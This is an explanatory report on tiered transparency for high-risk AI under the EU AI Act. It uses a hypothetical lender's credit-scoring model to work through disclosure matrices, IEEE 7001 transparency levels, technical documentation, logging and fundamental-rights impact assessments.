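# Tiered transparency for high-risk AI: internal documentation, auditor reports and consumer explanations

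## What tiered transparency is and who is involved

Tiered transparency means giving different audiences different information about the same AI system, on different terms. Organisations that use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit rarely tell everyone the same things, whether or not they have a written policy about it. The engineers who build and run the system have its full documentation. Auditors and regulators can see much of the same material, plus evidence of how the system performs, but they must keep it confidential. The people affected by the decisions get something far shorter, usually a notice that AI is in use and a few reasons. Each of these levels is a tier, defined by its audience and the terms on which that audience gets the information.

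### One refused loan

If a lender uses an AI system to score loan applications and turns down an applicant with a steady salary, three people may want information about the refusal.

To find out whether something went wrong, an engineer at the lender needs the inputs exactly as the system received them, the version of the model that ran that day, the score, the cut-off, and the steps that turned the application form into numbers. If the software had read a monthly salary as an annual one, for example, she could find the mistake within minutes in the log of that day's inputs, but not in a general description of the model.

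An auditor might test a lender's claim that its system treats two groups of applicants alike. A single refusal is almost no evidence for or against that claim, so the auditor needs records of thousands of decisions, including each applicant's group and, for each loan made, whether the borrower repaid it. The auditor also needs to know how the lender selected the records, because it could choose ones that make the system look fair.

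The applicant must decide whether to contest the refusal, probably within weeks and without a lawyer. She needs to know where to send an objection and which facts counted against her, so that she can check them against her own records. Mike (2026), writing on automated decisions under EU data-protection law, concludes that explanation is legally necessary for contesting such decisions but insufficient without safeguards such as real human oversight and a right to challenge. On that view, the disclosure should include both the reasons for the refusal and the address for objections.

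Usefulness alone is a reason to have tiers. An applicant could do little with the engineer's log, and an auditor who saw only the reasons given to that applicant could not learn why anyone else was refused.

The other argument for tiers, which is more contentious, is secrecy. *High-risk AI transparency* (Söderlund, 2025) collects the usual reasons: competitors could copy a system whose workings are public, users could manipulate it, and disclosure could expose the people whose data trained it. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to guard it. This protection can last indefinitely. But Söderlund notes that firms also use it to hide discrimination, careless programming and unrepresentative data. It can also make even a simple decision tree impossible for outsiders to inspect.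 Anyone judging a tiered policy therefore has to ask whether each missing item was left out because the audience could not use it or because the organisation would rather not show it, even though the two cases look the same from outside.

### Terms

Transparency ordinarily means that outsiders can see how something works. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, uses the term more broadly. Under recital 27, in the Act's preamble, transparency includes traceability, explainability and letting people know that they are dealing with an AI system. The recital also divides information by audience, since deployers, the organisations that use the system, should be told what it can and cannot do, while affected persons should be told about their rights.

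Explainability is narrower than transparency. It is the degree to which someone can give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. A bank could be very transparent by publishing every parameter of its model, without anyone being able to explain a given score. It could also explain each score but keep the model secret, and then nobody outside the bank could check whether the explanations were true. An explanation also has to suit its reader. The guidelines of PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, call for explanations that fit the expertise of the person concerned, such as a layperson, regulator or researcher.

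One decision usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, the official online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The imaginary lender bought its scoring model from a vendor, so the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender had commissioned a model and run it under its own name, it would have been both, and would have had to do the provider's paperwork itself.

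The provider gives the deployer instructions for use, which explain what the system is for and how to use it properly. Under Recital 72 of the Act, deployers should be able to understand how the system works and where it is weak, and the instructions should cover its characteristics, capabilities and limits. A lender that buys a model can explain to others only what it gets from the vendor or learns from its own testing.

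An affected person is anyone the system helps make a decision about, including an applicant who is refused and so never becomes a customer. The Act relies on this term without defining it. A European Parliament draft reproduced by Digital Policy Alert defined it to cover groups as well as individuals, but the final Article 3 omits the definition. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's roles and the flow of information between them, counts six primary categories of actor in Article 3, and affected persons are not among them.

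A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously affect safety, rights or access to essentials. In the EU, the term legally covers the systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Some are parts of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud.

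Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on what it is used for. In the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, a score is high-risk if it supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, or if a credit agency passes it to a third party deciding on housing or a phone contract. A tool that sorts customers for marketing is not high-risk, nor is a system that handles complaints about refused loans, provided it does not reassess creditworthiness.

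Risk classes are easy to confuse with transparency tiers because both have levels, but risk classes group systems while tiers group readers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The lender's scoring model belongs to one of these classes but has readers in every tier. Its class determines how much the law demands, but not who may see what.

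### Auditors, regulators and the public

Auditors and regulators share a tier because both can read confidential material that the public cannot, but their powers are very different. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor hired by the organisation sees only what the contract allows. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, does not need the organisation's consent. According to Söderlund, it has full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets used to train and test it, and it can carry out unannounced on-site inspections.

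The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for certain systems, including many on very large online platforms. The amending law of July 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows its officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can also fine a firm and impose daily penalties until it complies. A hired auditor who is refused access can only report the refusal. However, the AI Office may appoint outside auditors to help it, and those auditors then work with its authority.

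Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, can also obtain documentation from the same tier. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets them do so through the market surveillance authority where their work requires it. Everyone who enforces the Act must keep what they obtain confidential, including source code and trade secrets.

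The public is another audience. Most people will never open a technical summary, but journalists, academics, consumer organisations and trade unions will read it on their behalf. Söderlund lists several legal scholars who would also let civil-society organisations review systems for accuracy and bias. These specialist readers currently have no power to demand information and usually see only what an organisation publishes, but they can tell anyone what they find, which an auditor under a confidentiality agreement often cannot do.

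### Where the idea comes from

Layered privacy notices were an early model for tiered transparency. The first screen gives a few lines, such as who is collecting the data and why, and links to the full policy. This helps because people often don't read long notices. But anyone can open every layer, so the layers divide information by how much detail readers want and don't account for confidentiality.

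In a 2010 article on internet intermediaries such as search engines, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", meaning disclosure to a body that owes a duty of confidentiality instead of to the public. He wrote that such transparency "should be qualified in order to protect important intellectual property interests". In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) extended the argument to finance and Silicon Valley. He argued that government agencies should be able to "look under the hood" of advanced technologies without waiting for a lawsuit.

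Pasquale's example shows how confidential access can fail. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The investigation led to a recommendation to sue, but the commission closed the case before it reached a court and gave the public only a short statement. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was weak or whether, as Pasquale suspected, politically appointed commissioners had overruled the recommendation. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 over similar allegations. Söderlund concludes from this literature that confidential access works only if the body that has it also has technical and social expertise, independence from outside pressure, and the power to impose sanctions.

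Several scholars have proposed versions of the same idea, including a board of technical experts with access to source code and training data, a trusted third party, and an American regulator for algorithms modelled on the one for drugs. Söderlund argues that the AI Act now puts qualified transparency into law, but she has serious reservations because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, national authorities have a very wide range of systems to supervise, and some models remain hard to understand even when everything is disclosed. If she is right, much of the expert tier in Europe will operate only when an authority decides to investigate.

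The third strand starts from the affected person. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, studied the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives individuals rights and requires organisations to assess risky data processing in advance. They found that the debate had focused too narrowly on whether individuals have a right to an explanation, and proposed that organisations use the compulsory assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations". An earlier version of the work, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, group-level explanations, and legal justification.

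The group layer is the main addition, because an applicant can receive an accurate explanation of her own refusal and still have no way of knowing that people like her are refused far more often than others.

### When the EU's rules apply

The Act's high-risk duties on technical documentation, logs, information for deployers and human oversight are the most relevant to a tiered policy. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 113, as amended, and the related transitional rules set this timetable.

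| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the notices under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
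| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, older systems included |

The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. The delay for Annex III is sixteen months.

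That postponement did not cover Article 50, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, treats the article's notices as the main new compliance task of August 2026. The notices concern chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, among other uses. If the lender has a chatbot on its website, it must make sure visitors know they are talking to a machine. The lender's scoring model does not fall under Article 50 merely because it produces scores.

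Article 111(2) could matter more to the lender than any of the dates. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the duties began only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the 2026 Regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale or into use, so even a copy sold years later can be exempt. If the vendor sold its first copy before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties may not apply to the lender's model for a long time. A redesign would end the exemption, but it is harder to say whether retraining on newer data would.

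The lender would be unwise to rely on this exemption, because the vendor decides when the design changes and a product update could end it. The exemption also does not affect other law. The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

### The lender's figures

The lender handles 100,000 applications a year, from two groups that an equality body might want to compare.

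| | Applications | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60,000 | 42,000 | 18,000 | 70% |
| Group B | 40,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 | 52.5% |
| Total | 100,000 | 63,000 | 37,000 | 63% |

Group B makes up 40% of the applicants and just over half of the refusals. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The groups may differ in income or existing debt, so an accurate model would approve them at different rates. Or the model may underrate people in group B who would have repaid. Neither approval counts nor the reasons given to individual applicants, even if truthful, can distinguish between these explanations. An auditor with repayment records could partly distinguish between them, but the lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

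The lender's size also limits what it can offer the people it turns down. It refuses 37,000 applications a year, so it has to explain about a hundred decisions a day. Software will have to draft most of these explanations, and a mistake in the template could reach thousands of people before anyone complains.

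## Deciding which audience receives which information

A disclosure matrix is a table with a row for each item of information about a system and a column for each audience. Each cell states what that audience receives, when and in what form, and the table gives a reason wherever an audience receives less than the whole item. Without this table, the lender's complaints desk and press office will each decide alone what to tell people about the same model, and they will eventually contradict each other.

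### The procedure

The lender can fill in its matrix in six steps. It should work out what each audience needs before it considers what to withhold. Otherwise, it will base its disclosures on what it wants to keep secret rather than on what the audiences need.

1. List the items of information. ISO/IEC (2025), a standard from two international standards bodies, classifies the kinds of information that can make an AI system transparent and relates them to the objectives of different audiences, so it is a useful check for forgotten items. If an item doesn't exist, such as repayment records for applicants the lender refused, it stays on the list with a note that nobody has it.
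2. Name each audience and the action it must be able to take. "Understand the system" is too vague to test, but "object to a refusal before the deadline" is specific enough. This step belongs at the start of a project, which is where *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) also puts it, because engineers cannot disclose a log that the software never kept.
3. Set the least information that makes the action possible. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, has a similar measure, under which information should be accessible "to the degree needed and possible". The lender can test what is needed by giving a draft notice to a few people and watching whether they can work out what to dispute. "Possible" is a weaker standard, since it could excuse almost any omission.
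4. Name the specific harm of giving more. The result of step 3 is a minimum, and the audience should get the rest of the item too unless the lender can state who would suffer and how. "Commercially sensitive" fails this test. "Fraudsters could learn which forged payslips the model accepts" passes it. Too much detail can also overwhelm readers, but the lender can solve that by moving the detail to a second page.
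5. Choose the form and the terms of access. The form includes the language and the length. The terms settle when the audience gets the item, where it may read it and whom it may tell. An item that is too sensitive to publish may still be safe to show an auditor on the lender's premises.
6. Write down the reason for each gap, who decided on it and when someone will look at it again. Some reasons expire. A security weakness, for instance, is dangerous to publish only until the engineers have fixed it.

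### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, one of the first international standards on transparency, sets numbered levels for how much information each audience receives. IEEE (2022), a large professional association of engineers, published it in March 2022 and still lists it as active. The standard covers software as well as robots, and IEEE gives an example of the harm it is meant to address: a loan application that fails because of a faulty credit score.

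In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard that divides audiences into five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and a system can score high for one group and low for another. Every level is a feature that a system either has or lacks, so an assessor can check it. The working group meant level 1 to match what well-designed systems already offered and the higher levels to go beyond ordinary practice.

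| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios (for a robot, a manual) | A recording of the situation before and during the accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | The same log in a standard format, plus the main decisions |
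| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system does in a given situation | As level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | As level 4, plus tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' column follows the 2021 article, which describes the levels for robots. That article had not yet defined level 5 for end users, so the definition above comes from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). That paper relied on a slightly later draft and found no significant differences between the draft and the published standard in the parts it used. The final version keeps the five groups, although IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the last more broadly, as expert advisers in litigation or administrative proceedings.

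At level 1, a system identifies itself to the general public as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Safety certifiers start with documents that show how the designers tested the system. At level 3 they get a simulation of the system, and higher levels can require source code. If the system learns from data, certifiers also need to know where its training data came from. Expert witnesses draw on what the other groups receive and also get evidence about the company, starting with certified quality management at level 1 and reaching complete audit trails at level 4.

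The levels for accident investigators are cumulative, so a system at level 4 must also have everything in levels 1 to 3. An investigator reconstructing one event needs the lower levels to make sense of the higher ones. If a log records "income too low" as the reason for a refusal, she cannot check it unless the log also records the income.

The levels for end users are not cumulative, because they can be different ways to reach the same understanding. Someone who has practised with an interactive guide may never need the manual, so a designer can supply either or both. A single number for the user levels would be misleading, because "level 3" could apply whether or not a manual exists. Winfield and colleagues therefore list each user level separately in their examples.

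Treating the user levels as alternatives works better for a robot than for a loan, where the lender should provide both a general description of the scoring and an explanation of any refusal. The description helps applicants decide whether to apply, so they need it before they hand over their data. The explanation comes later and serves a different purpose.

### What the hospital robot's makers must justify

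Winfield and colleagues also show how to use the levels before a system exists. They imagine a company that makes household vacuum robots and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. The specification calls for levels 1 and 2 for users and the general public, level 3 for certifiers and accident investigators, and level 4 for expert witnesses. The design then undergoes an ethical risk assessment, and the company revises it until the product is feasible and acceptable.

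The company has to explain why it leaves out certain levels, and these explanations are useful because anyone can check them against the product. It omits user levels 3 and 4, which provide explanations on request, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It also omits investigator levels 4 and 5, because a robot that has so few behaviours and does not learn hardly needs a log of its reasons. If a later model did learn, these reasons would no longer apply and the company would have to reconsider.

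The specification is less thorough about the other groups. For example, it gives no reason for stopping at level 3 for certifiers, although higher levels can include source code. A lender that copied this format should add the missing reasons.

The lender could not copy the reasons, because its model learned from past loans and a warning light cannot explain an applicant's score. By the company's reasoning, the lender would need a log of the reasons for each decision (investigator level 4) and an explanation for the applicant (user level 3).

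If a vendor says its model complies with IEEE 7001, the lender should ask which level it reaches for each of the five groups, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading.

Even a full set of levels leaves a lot undecided. The standard contains a credit-scoring scenario, in which a loans company asks the provider of its scoring system for user levels 1 to 3. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, including engineers and product managers, and showed each of them one level in either this scenario or one about video moderation. Only four found the level appropriate, while eleven accepted it under certain conditions and seven rejected it. Those who heard the credit scenario were more critical, and all of them found the level incomplete, unrealistic or badly suited to the setting.

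One product manager in finance objected that a refused applicant cannot learn from general information what to do next, and that without this "it's just a justification from the provider". A software engineer imagined a malicious colleague who had several true reasons for a refusal and chose the most offensive one. The interviewees were mostly based in France and came through the researchers' own networks. No loan applicants took part, so the study cannot show what applicants would find useful. But the product manager's objection is a strong argument for step 2, because a level describes a feature without specifying what anyone should be able to do with it. IEEE states that the standard gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system.

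### The lender's matrix

The lender's matrix has ten items and four audiences. Each heading includes the action from step 2.

| Item | Engineers: find and fix faults | Auditor and regulators: test the lender's claims | Applicant: contest or reapply | Public: compare and question lenders | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Full statement | Full statement | Full statement, before applying | Full statement, online | No gap |
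| Training data sources | Vendor's description | Vendor's description, plus data samples on site | Vendor's description, online | Vendor's description, online | Samples contain personal data |
| Features | List with exact definitions | List with exact definitions | List, online; exact definitions where faking is impractical | Same as applicant | Gaming |
| Weights | None; engineers can only query the model | Inspection at the vendor's premises | None | None | Vendor's trade secret |
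| Thresholds | Current and past cut-offs | Current and past cut-offs | "Narrowly below" or "well below", with the refusal | Dates of changes, online | Exact scores would help people probe the model |
| Error rates by group | Monthly figures | Monthly figures and the records behind them | Link to public figures | Yearly figures, online | Figures for tiny groups could identify people |
| Logs | All entries | Sample chosen by the auditor, without names; regulators on demand | Her own inputs, on request | None | Other people's personal data; gaming |
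| Known limits | Full list | Full list | Full list except fraud loopholes, online | Same as applicant | Fraud |
| Audit findings | Full report | Full report | Link to summary | Summary with adverse findings, online | Vendor's secrets; security flaws until fixed |
| Reasons for one decision | Reasons, inputs and score | The same, for sampled cases | Main reasons and where to object, with the refusal | Yearly count of each reason, online | Personal data; gaming |

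How much the lender discloses about each feature, meaning a fact about an applicant that the model uses, should depend on how easy it is to fake. If applicants knew that the model uses exactly three months of bank statements, some would tidy up their accounts for three months and then apply. The lender can cite that specific harm as a reason to withhold the exact period. An applicant can hardly change the age of their oldest bank account, so the lender can publish the definition of that feature in full.

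The weights are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. The vendor owns and keeps them, so the lender cannot promise its auditor access unless its contract with the vendor provides for an inspection. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers, advises organisations to consider openness when choosing a supplier. That is also when the lender has the most bargaining power. The applicant can dispute a wrong income far more easily than a coefficient, so she loses less from her empty cell than it might seem.

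To decide what to do next, a refused applicant needs to know whether her score was just below the cut-off or far below it, but not the exact score. If she missed narrowly, it may be worth paying off a credit card and reapplying, but if she was far below, she might do better to look elsewhere. Giving an exact score after every attempt would let someone submit slightly different applications and learn how the model reacts to each change. The auditor needs the past cut-offs as well as the current one, because a higher cut-off can produce thousands of extra refusals without any change to the model.

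Error rates by group are difficult to report because the lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. It can count defaults but not wrongful refusals, which matter most to the people it turned down. The public cell should give each group's approval rate and default rate, and state plainly that nobody has measured wrongful refusals. Embarrassment is not a harm under step 4, so the lender can't withhold approval rates because they look bad. If it expects journalists to misread the figures, it can print an explanation beside them.

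The last row needs care because reasons are an interpretation. Winfield and colleagues report that the group that drafted IEEE 7001 debated whether a plain log was enough or whether audiences needed an explanation, which might introduce errors or bias. The applicant needs the explanation, since a log entry would mean little to her. The auditor should have both the log and the explanation for the same cases, to check whether the reasons match what the system recorded.

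### Role or purpose

IEEE 7001 sorts people by role, an approach that Suresh, Gomez and colleagues criticize in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021). They reviewed research on who needs to understand machine-learning models and found that most of it classified people by either job or expertise. They argue that both methods hide important differences. In a hospital, for example, doctors and patients might both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model even though they need very different explanations. People in different roles can also share goals. Developers and people contesting a decision may all want to know whether a model is biased, and activists may want to run test cases, which most schemes treat as a developer's task.

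They instead describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. An applicant who earns most of her income in summer may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows better than an engineer why her March payslip is misleading. A scale from novice to expert would put her at the bottom and leave out this knowledge.

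Winfield and colleagues report that IEEE 7001's drafters sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group would want transparency. Without a purpose, they struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

There is still a good practical case for roles, because a lender can check them. It can verify that someone works for its auditor, make her sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if she breaks it. A stranger who asks for the exact definition of a feature may want to contest a refusal or to sell advice on how to beat the model, and the lender cannot verify which. A separate column for every combination of knowledge and need would also be hard to maintain. Suresh and colleagues tested their framework by using it to describe 58 research papers, which is much easier than using it to run a disclosure policy.

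Purpose seems to be the better guide to what information someone needs, and role the better guide to the terms on which she can have it. Standards are starting to combine the two. ISO/IEC, for example, lists transparency objectives and stakeholder roles side by side in its chapter on needs. In the lender's case, a debt adviser who helps an applicant contest a refusal shares the applicant's purpose, so with her consent he should receive the same information. A journalist whose own application failed is entitled to the information in both the applicant's column and the public one.

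An applicant who suspects discrimination remains an awkward case because she has the same purpose as an auditor, but the lender cannot give her thousands of other people's records. She has to rely on the public column or on someone with confidential access.

### Whether the public gets too little

A rule that gives each audience only the minimum it needs could easily leave the public with almost nothing, especially if the organisation decides what the public needs. Smith and Luka report a 2026 survey in which 400 end users, developers and policymakers rated the importance and availability of thirteen kinds of transparency. The gaps between importance and availability were largest for end users, both for on-screen features and for information about how organisations govern their systems. Many end users mainly wanted to know whether a system was trustworthy at all, which Smith and Luka argue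 they cannot establish from individual interactions with it. They add that legal duties towards users mostly go no further than telling them that AI is involved.

The survey covered generative AI such as chatbots, so its results may not carry over to credit scoring. It also measured what people thought was available, so some of the gap could be existing information they never found. Only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card, a short document describing a model's uses, performance and limits.

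Publishing more may still be worth a lender's effort despite that figure, because most people rely on journalists and consumer groups to read the information for them. When the Apple Card launched in 2019, customers noticed that some spouses who shared their finances had received very different credit limits. Without an explanation, many concluded that the system discriminated against women, and regulators investigated. Couples could raise a suspicion by comparing their limits, but they couldn't find out how common the pattern was. Published figures for men and women would have given outsiders a better starting point for investigating it.

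This defence of tiering works only if the public column contains information specialists can use. A trade union, for example, can compare a lender's approval and default rates with those of other lenders, but it can't use a statement such as "we regularly test our system for fairness". The column could have a short version for most people and a detailed one for specialists, like the UK's two-tier standard for public bodies.

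The other defence is to make the organisation justify every gap, as the makers of the hospital robot did for some of theirs. Its weakness is that the organisation judges its own reasons. Smith and Luka separate protective reasons for secrecy, such as preventing misuse, from commercial ones, such as guarding a product's image, but they list liability over training data under both. So a lender that writes only "liability" in the last column has not explained whether it is protecting borrowers or itself.

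The lender can make its reasons easier to challenge by having the auditor review them and by publishing the matrix, including the empty cells. The published matrix would show that the weights and the full audit report exist without disclosing their contents. An equality body that doubted one of the reasons would then know which document to ask the regulator for.

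## Writing and maintaining the internal documentation

The lender can disclose only what someone has recorded, so it should write the engineers' documentation first and draw the shorter disclosures from it.

A competent newcomer should be able to work from this documentation without asking the people who wrote it. The 2011 US guidance on bank models, which the Society of Actuaries (2016) quotes, called for enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates". Understanding is hard to test directly, so the lender can ask the newcomer to use the documentation to reproduce a past result, find a fault and judge a proposed change.

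To reproduce a refusal, a reviewer must run the same inputs through the same version of the software and get the same score. This requires a working copy that the reviewer can at least query, since a description of the old version is not enough. To find a fault, the reviewer also needs the intermediate steps. If the software misreads a monthly salary as an annual one, a log of only what the model received will show a low income, so the log must also include what the applicant entered.

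Engineers need to know the reasons for earlier choices to judge a change. For example, an engineer may want to delete a rule that ignores overtime pay because the rule looks obsolete. She first needs to know whether a colleague added it after a wave of defaults.

The lender can run this test once a year by giving an engineer from another team ten old decisions and a day to reproduce them. The consultancy PwC lists reducing dependence on key people among the purposes of model documentation, and the test can reveal that dependence before one of them resigns.

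### The technical documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for a high-risk system's technical documentation, so the lender's vendor has to write it. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must finish the documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date. The documentation must show national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify some high-risk systems) that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points.

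| Point | Required contents | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: purpose, provider, version, hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use | Scores consumer loans, not mortgages; version 4.1 |
| 2 | Detailed description of the system's parts and development | Features, training data, design choices, test reports |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable harms, human oversight, input data | Less accurate for people with a short credit history |
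| 4 | Why the performance measures suit the system | Why the vendor measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk |
| 5 | Risk management system | Risks found, such as underrating seasonal workers, and the remedies |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Dated history of versions |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | List of standards, with the parts applied |
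| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy |
| 9 | System and plan for monitoring performance after sale | How the vendor collects default figures from lenders |

Point 4 can expose a bad model because it requires the vendor to justify its performance measure. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95% of the time but useless, because it never identifies a borrower who will default. A vendor that has to explain why accuracy is the right measure will find it harder to advertise that 95%.

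Point 2 is the longest and covers eight subjects:

- the steps of development, including any ready-made systems from third parties
- the system's logic, what it optimises for, and the assumptions and trade-offs behind the design
- the architecture and the computing resources
- the training data, including its origin, selection, labelling and cleaning
- the human oversight that the system needs
- changes that the provider has planned in advance
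- testing, including for potentially discriminatory effects, with signed and dated reports
- cybersecurity

The design assumptions help a newcomer judge a change, and the labelling procedure can help her find a fault. For example, a vendor might label a borrower as defaulting after one missed payment or after three months without payment, and the two definitions would produce quite different models. But Annex IV has no item for the source code or the trained model. A file could satisfy every item and still leave the newcomer unable to reproduce a single score, so the engineers should archive a working copy of each version with its description.

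The Act already let small and medium-sized firms present the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extends this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. Firms that choose this option must use a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept. The form still has to cover the elements of Annex IV, but a lender that buys from a small vendor may get less detailed documentation.

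Another change gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan in point 9, according to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. That is only three months before the duties begin for credit scoring. Readers with an older copy of the Act can check it against the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks each addition and deletion.

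The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why other data would not do, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Nobody can rerun a bias test after its data is deleted, so the file should keep the test's method, code, group sizes and results, which will be the only evidence left.

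### Logs and how long to keep them

Logs add to the general description in the technical documentation by recording what a system did in particular cases. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during its use.

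The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so the vendor of a credit model has to decide for itself which events are relevant. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging now out for comment, has separate clauses on events for monitoring by the provider and events for monitoring by the deployer.

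For each decision, the lender should log:

- the application as the applicant submitted it, and the inputs as the model received them
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software, and the cut-off that day
- the score and the reasons the model returned
- the name of any employee who reviewed the case, what she changed and why
- the version of the letter that went out

The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering advice on the Act, also recommends recording users' changes and defining who may read the logs.

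*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient where people and AI decide together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors does not capture. At the lender, for example, an employee might confirm every refusal within four seconds without reading the file, and the log would still show a human review each time.

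No court has yet decided whether Article 12 demands more than system logs. The lender still has good reason to record whether the reviewer opened the application, because doing so takes little effort. It should also count how often reviewers overrule the model. The OCC (2011), which regulates US national banks, wrote that a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision.

The minimum retention period is much longer for technical documentation than for logs. Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* text requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers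 that are financial institutions keep both the logs and the documentation as part of the files that financial law already requires.

Six months is too short a time for a lender to keep its logs. A lender that receives 100,000 applications a year would have about 50,000 decisions on file at any time, but almost none old enough to show whether the borrower repaid. It should keep the logs for approved loans until it knows the outcome, and the logs for refusals until the time limit for legal claims has passed. Data-protection law does not allow it to keep personal data indefinitely in case they become useful, so it should record the reason for each retention period.

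The ten-year retention period gives the lender limited protection. It runs from the date the system went on the market, so a lender that buys in the eighth year can count on only two more years. The vendor must keep the files for the authorities, not for its customers. If the vendor goes bankrupt, national rules determine how the authorities can still get the files, but the lender has to make its own arrangements.

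### The lender's impact assessment

The lender must write one important document itself. The European Commission's *Article 27* page requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

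- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The document's value depends on how specific the third and fourth parts are. Terms like "loan applicants" and "unfair refusal" could describe any model, but if the lender writes that hotel workers apply mostly in winter, when their payslips are lowest, its staff know which refusals to check.

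The lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the AI Office. It must also update the information when it considers any part out of date. Because the lender makes that judgement itself, it should set firm triggers for updates, such as a new model version or a new loan product.

If the lender's data-protection impact assessment already covers a point, Regulation 2026/1744 lets the new assessment refer to the relevant section or include it. A reference should name the version of the data-protection assessment, because someone may later rewrite that section without knowing that another assessment depends on it.

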